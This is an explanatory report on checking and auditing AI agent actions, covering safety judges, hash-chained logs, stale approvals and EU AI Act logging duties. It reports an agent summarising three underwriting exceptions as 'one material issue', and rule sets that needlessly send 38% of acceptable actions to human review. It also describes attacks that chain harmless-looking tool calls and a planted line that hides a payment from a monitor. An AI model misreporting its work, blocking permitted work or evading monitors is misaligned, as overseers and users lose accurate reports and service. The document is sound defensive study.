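*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) measured how long two judges took to review an agent's actions. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step. The paper's own judge, which reasons before it decides, added 1.57 seconds per step, while Llama Guard 3, a classifier that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", added 0.15 seconds. Over 20 steps, the paper's judge would add about 31 seconds and Llama Guard 3 would add 3.

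The slower judge decides whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse, and explains its choice. On the test set, it executed about 5% of the actions it should have asked about and needlessly asked about roughly 5% of those it should have executed. These rates were 15% and 14% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 27% and 8% for GPT-5.5. The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on 7,767 examples labelled in the same way as the test, while the other models had only a prompt. On an email service absent from its training data, Safety Sentry's rates were 8% and 16%.

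Under Wahi's rule, a mechanical rejection always overrides a judge's approval. The airline can therefore evaluate R1 to R3 first and skip the judge whenever one of them fails. It could also run a fast classifier on every remaining message and send only those with medium scores to a slower reasoning judge. In the three-score example, the judge would receive about 164 of the 10,000 messages. The judge reads the messages themselves, so the classifier's trade-off curve doesn't limit it, but the five violations with low scores never reach it.

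## Keeping records that let others check a decision

Suppose the customer complains in June that the airline refused the $420 in December. By then, the ledger has new entries and the airline may have changed its rules. An auditor has to find the decision, see the facts and rule version it was based on, rerun the check and get the same verdict. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, adds that the auditor should learn who authorised an action and what information the agent had retrieved.

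A record of the denial could contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Decision 1, 3 December 2026, 10:15:04 |
| Proposal, word for word | Refund, customer C1042, $420, "Flight cancelled" |
| Model | Name and version |
| Facts and their sources | Price $420, paid 1 November (ticket system); cancelled by airline (flight system); $130 refunded today (ledger) |
| Rules | Refund rules, version 7 |
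| Results | R1 pass, R3 pass, R2 fail (550 > 500), R4 not checked |
| Decision | Deny |
| Human approval | None |
| Effect | No payment; today's total still $130 |

The record must include the $130 itself because the day's total changed as soon as the airline paid the $290. In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) prefer references to sensitive evidence over copies, which limits how far private data spreads. A reference lets others check the decision only if it leads to a version of the data that nobody can change.

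Recording the rule version is just as important. If the airline has since raised the cap to $600, today's rules would allow the $420, but the denial was still correct in December. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) distinguishes historical replay, which applies the rules in force at the time, from re-execution, which tests the current software on old inputs.

To check a decision, a reviewer needs to know which saved files belong together. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 runs of agents that develop trading strategies. When the files were linked by stage of work, a language model acting as auditor found all the required evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. When the same files were in no order, it found 43% of the evidence, and none of the decisions could be replayed. The auditor had a limited number of lookups, so a patient person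 might have done better.

### Why the model's own account isn't enough

A model's explanation of its proposal is just more generated text, however fluent it is. *Hearsay* (2026), which examines the logs that agent software writes, points out that a log row containing an agent's words shows only that the agent produced them.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an insurance example. A program finds three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines in an application, but the agent summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy. A junior underwriter, relying on the summary, approves it. If the log kept only the summary, nobody could discover the mistake. The paper's log therefore labels facts and the agent's assertions separately, and doesn't let an assertion replace a fact. The labels show only where an entry came from,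 so if a document is misread, the log still records the error as a fact.

Rerunning the model doesn't solve the problem either. Its output can vary even without random sampling, as Chejarla's *Anchor and Check* (2026) confirms for a hosted interface, and the provider may have replaced the model without notice. Replay should therefore start from the stored output, as it does in *ClaimReceipt* (2026), and repeat only the later steps. In one of their tests, He and Yu used this method to reconstruct all 7,500 actions that ran without an error in the reconstruction, but they didn't include denials.

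The record should also contain a judge's score and the threshold it was compared with. For example, the judge might give the message with the $290 refund a score of 0.08 when the threshold is 0.45. An auditor can use these numbers to confirm that the gate applied the threshold correctly, but has to read the message to decide whether 0.08 was a sensible score.

### Hash chains and signatures

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. Since an administrator may be able to bypass that restriction, the log should also make changes detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

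h_i = H(h_(i−1) followed by entry i)

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256. In a simpler version that can be checked by hand, each fingerprint is the last three digits of (31 × the previous fingerprint + the amount), with 0 as the previous fingerprint for the first record.

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denied $420 | 31 × 0 + 420 = 420 | 420 |
| 2 | Paid $290 | 31 × 420 + 290 = 13,310 | 310 |
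| 3 | Paid $130 with an employee's approval | 31 × 310 + 130 = 9,740 | 740 |

If someone changes the $290 to $190, the second fingerprint should be 210, not 310. If they replace that fingerprint too, the third one is wrong, because it should now be 640. With this toy function, a change to $1,290 would go undetected because it also gives 310. With SHA-256, finding such a substitute is practically impossible.

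Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate every fingerprint and produce a consistent chain that ends in 640. Only a copy of the original 740 held elsewhere would expose the change. Deleting the third entry also leaves a valid but shorter chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-designed DNA, therefore lets the verifier compare the log with a final fingerprint and entry count from an independent source. *Mandato* (2026) adds timestamps to regular checkpoints. If the airline sent its latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every night, tampering would go unnoticed only if it happened before that night's message.

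A digital signature connects an entry to the holder of a private key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) has a person sign the evidence and the decision together. An employee who approves the extra $130 would sign the figures along with the approval, so nobody could later change the figures without invalidating the signature. The refund system couldn't forge the approval, because it doesn't have the employee's key. But a thief with the key could forge it, and a dishonest employee could sign a bad decision. Requiring two people's signatures makes both harder.

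Publishing a file's fingerprint can show that the file existed and hasn't changed, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that it doesn't automatically prove authorship, authorisation or truthfulness. If a clerk entered the wrong flight number, the chain preserves that error.

Privacy law may require the airline to delete personal data. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the chain covers fingerprints of that data, so an operator can erase the data and still verify the chain. The auditor can then confirm that a decision took place, but can't rerun a rule on the erased data.

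### Actions missing from the log

A hash chain can't reveal that an event was never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and guarantees only the integrity of events that reach the recorder. Finding missing entries requires a second record from a different source.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm says that a person approves every external email. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one email, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email was sent, but the approval server's log has no approval for it. This single email disproves the firm's claim if the approval server's log is complete, but the claim may be undecidable if part of that log is missing. To support the claim, the auditor has to match every delivery with an approval.

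The airline can compare its decision log with the bank's list of payments. A payment without a matching decision may have bypassed the gate, and a decision to pay without a matching payment may mean the transfer failed.

### Approvals that later events make stale

A record can also show that a valid approval no longer applies. In another example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent is allowed to approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which is above the agent's limit.

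Their controller stores every input to the approval, including facts, thresholds, rule versions and the approver's authority. They call this the decision read set. If a later event changes any of these inputs, the permission to pay becomes stale and the controller decides again. In this case, it holds the payment and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

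- every registered action passes through the controller;
- every relevant event, including the expiry of an approval, enters the log before a later action that depends on it;
- nobody changes the log, the stored values or the old rule versions;
- no event can enter the log between the final check and the action.

The theorem on deterministic adjudication guarantees that the same log up to a given point, the same action, the same read set and the same rule versions always give the same decision. This follows because replay rebuilds the case from the log, and the fixed rules use no other information and call no model. The theorem is close to a restatement of the design, but it gives the airline a list of what to preserve. A second theorem guarantees that a stale permission never becomes valid again, so the controller has to make a new decision even if the estimate returns to $4,800.

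Rechecking the $5,000 limit at payment would also catch the $7,200, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge. The read set is more useful when a person relied on a fact that the rules don't mention. Suppose the employee approves the extra $130 because the ledger describes the day's first refund as compensation for a lost bag. An hour later, a correction shows that it was a partial refund of the same ticket. Rechecking R1 to R3 wouldn't stop the payment, because the employee has authority to exceed the cap. A controller would stop it if the read set included the ledger's description, but would otherwise let it through on the outdated approval.

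Bhadane and colleagues tested the controller on 42 cases that they wrote themselves. Later events invalidated 15 approvals. The controller held 14 of the actions in time, but the other had already gone out and needed compensation. The comparison system carried out all 15, but it was designed never to recheck an approval, so the test doesn't show an advantage over a gate that checks again at payment. The controller also referred 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the other system.

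### What recorded runs leave out

Rules about earlier events are useful only if the log contains those events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed existing recordings from AgentDojo and STAC through MonPoly, a program that checks such rules. STAC is a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one. Five rules required earlier approval for deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing devices and settings.

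The rules flagged the harmful final step in 71.8% of the STAC attacks. They flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also flagged 29.3% of the runs without an attack. DejaVu, a monitor from a different team, flagged exactly the same STAC attacks as MonPoly, so an auditor can get the same verdict without the operator's software.

The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals because the user gives one instruction at the start and never gets another turn. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore flags every payment, as a list of risky keywords would have. The recordings also lack timestamps, which rules such as "approval within the last 24 hours" need. In τ-bench, where a simulated customer keeps talking to the agent, 52.5% of runs contained an approval before the agent changed anything. The central finding is that the value of formal monitoring depends as much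 on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

Richer records improved the results on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

| Rule flags a payment if | Successful attacks flagged | Normal runs flagged | Flagged runs that one planted line hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was no earlier approval | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
| The payee is new to the account data | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
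| The payee is not in the result of a lookup the agent made | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

GPT-4o had only 25 normal runs, but across 700 normal runs with various models, the second rule removed 75 of the first rule's false alarms. The second and third rules performed the same until an attacker planted a line that made the payee look familiar. A log should therefore record which lookup each fact came from. The third rule would still fail if the attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

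Approvals also need their own field. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals from words in tool names, and at first their program counted the "ack" in "Slack" as an acknowledgement. They propose twelve fields for each event. The refund record already has most of them, but the airline would have to add a session number and a label for how much it trusts each source.

### Testing a gate on EU and Austrian rules

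VeriWeave Govern is a gate that stores its reasons, its assessment of the evidence and a fingerprint of the rules with every decision. It allows an action, denies it or sends it to a person for review. A prohibition overrides everything else, and missing evidence or an unknown action leads to review.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, divided equally among public administration, company IT, and data and AI governance. After the team had fixed the systems' answers, two people labelled the scenarios independently, without seeing those answers. They agreed on all 150, labelling 80 as allow, 20 as review and 50 as deny. This agreement suggests that the scenarios were clearer than many real cases.

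| System | Agreed with the labels | Wrongly allowed | Sent to review instead of allowed | Sent to review instead of denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriWeave Govern | 80.0% | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| OPA and Cedar, two general rule engines (each) | 80.0% | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, a language model | 97.3% | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The three rule-based systems probably scored the same because they used equivalent rules. The team's own provisional labels also differed from the human labels on 30 cases, always by choosing review instead of allow. The problem therefore seems to be overcautious rules rather than the software that evaluates them. In practice, these rules would make 30 of the 80 acceptable actions (38%) wait for a person.

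Gemma was clearly closer to the human labels. But only 70 scenarios called for something other than "allow", so even with zero wrong approvals, any of these systems could have a true wrong-approval rate of about 4%. An auditor can also replay the rule-based gate's decisions, but not Gemma's. The labels reflect two people's reading of simplified cases and don't establish what the law requires.

### What the EU AI Act requires

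According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation. The Article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. These include the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

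Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

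The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

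The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses. A refund assistant is probably not high-risk, but a system that decides whether a customer gets a loan may well be.

Neither article requires a formal proof, a certificate, a deterministic gate or a hash chain. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but they don't have to approve every decision. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A company could probably meet its general logging duty without storing the facts and rule version behind each decision, and an auditor then couldn't rerun a rule like R2.
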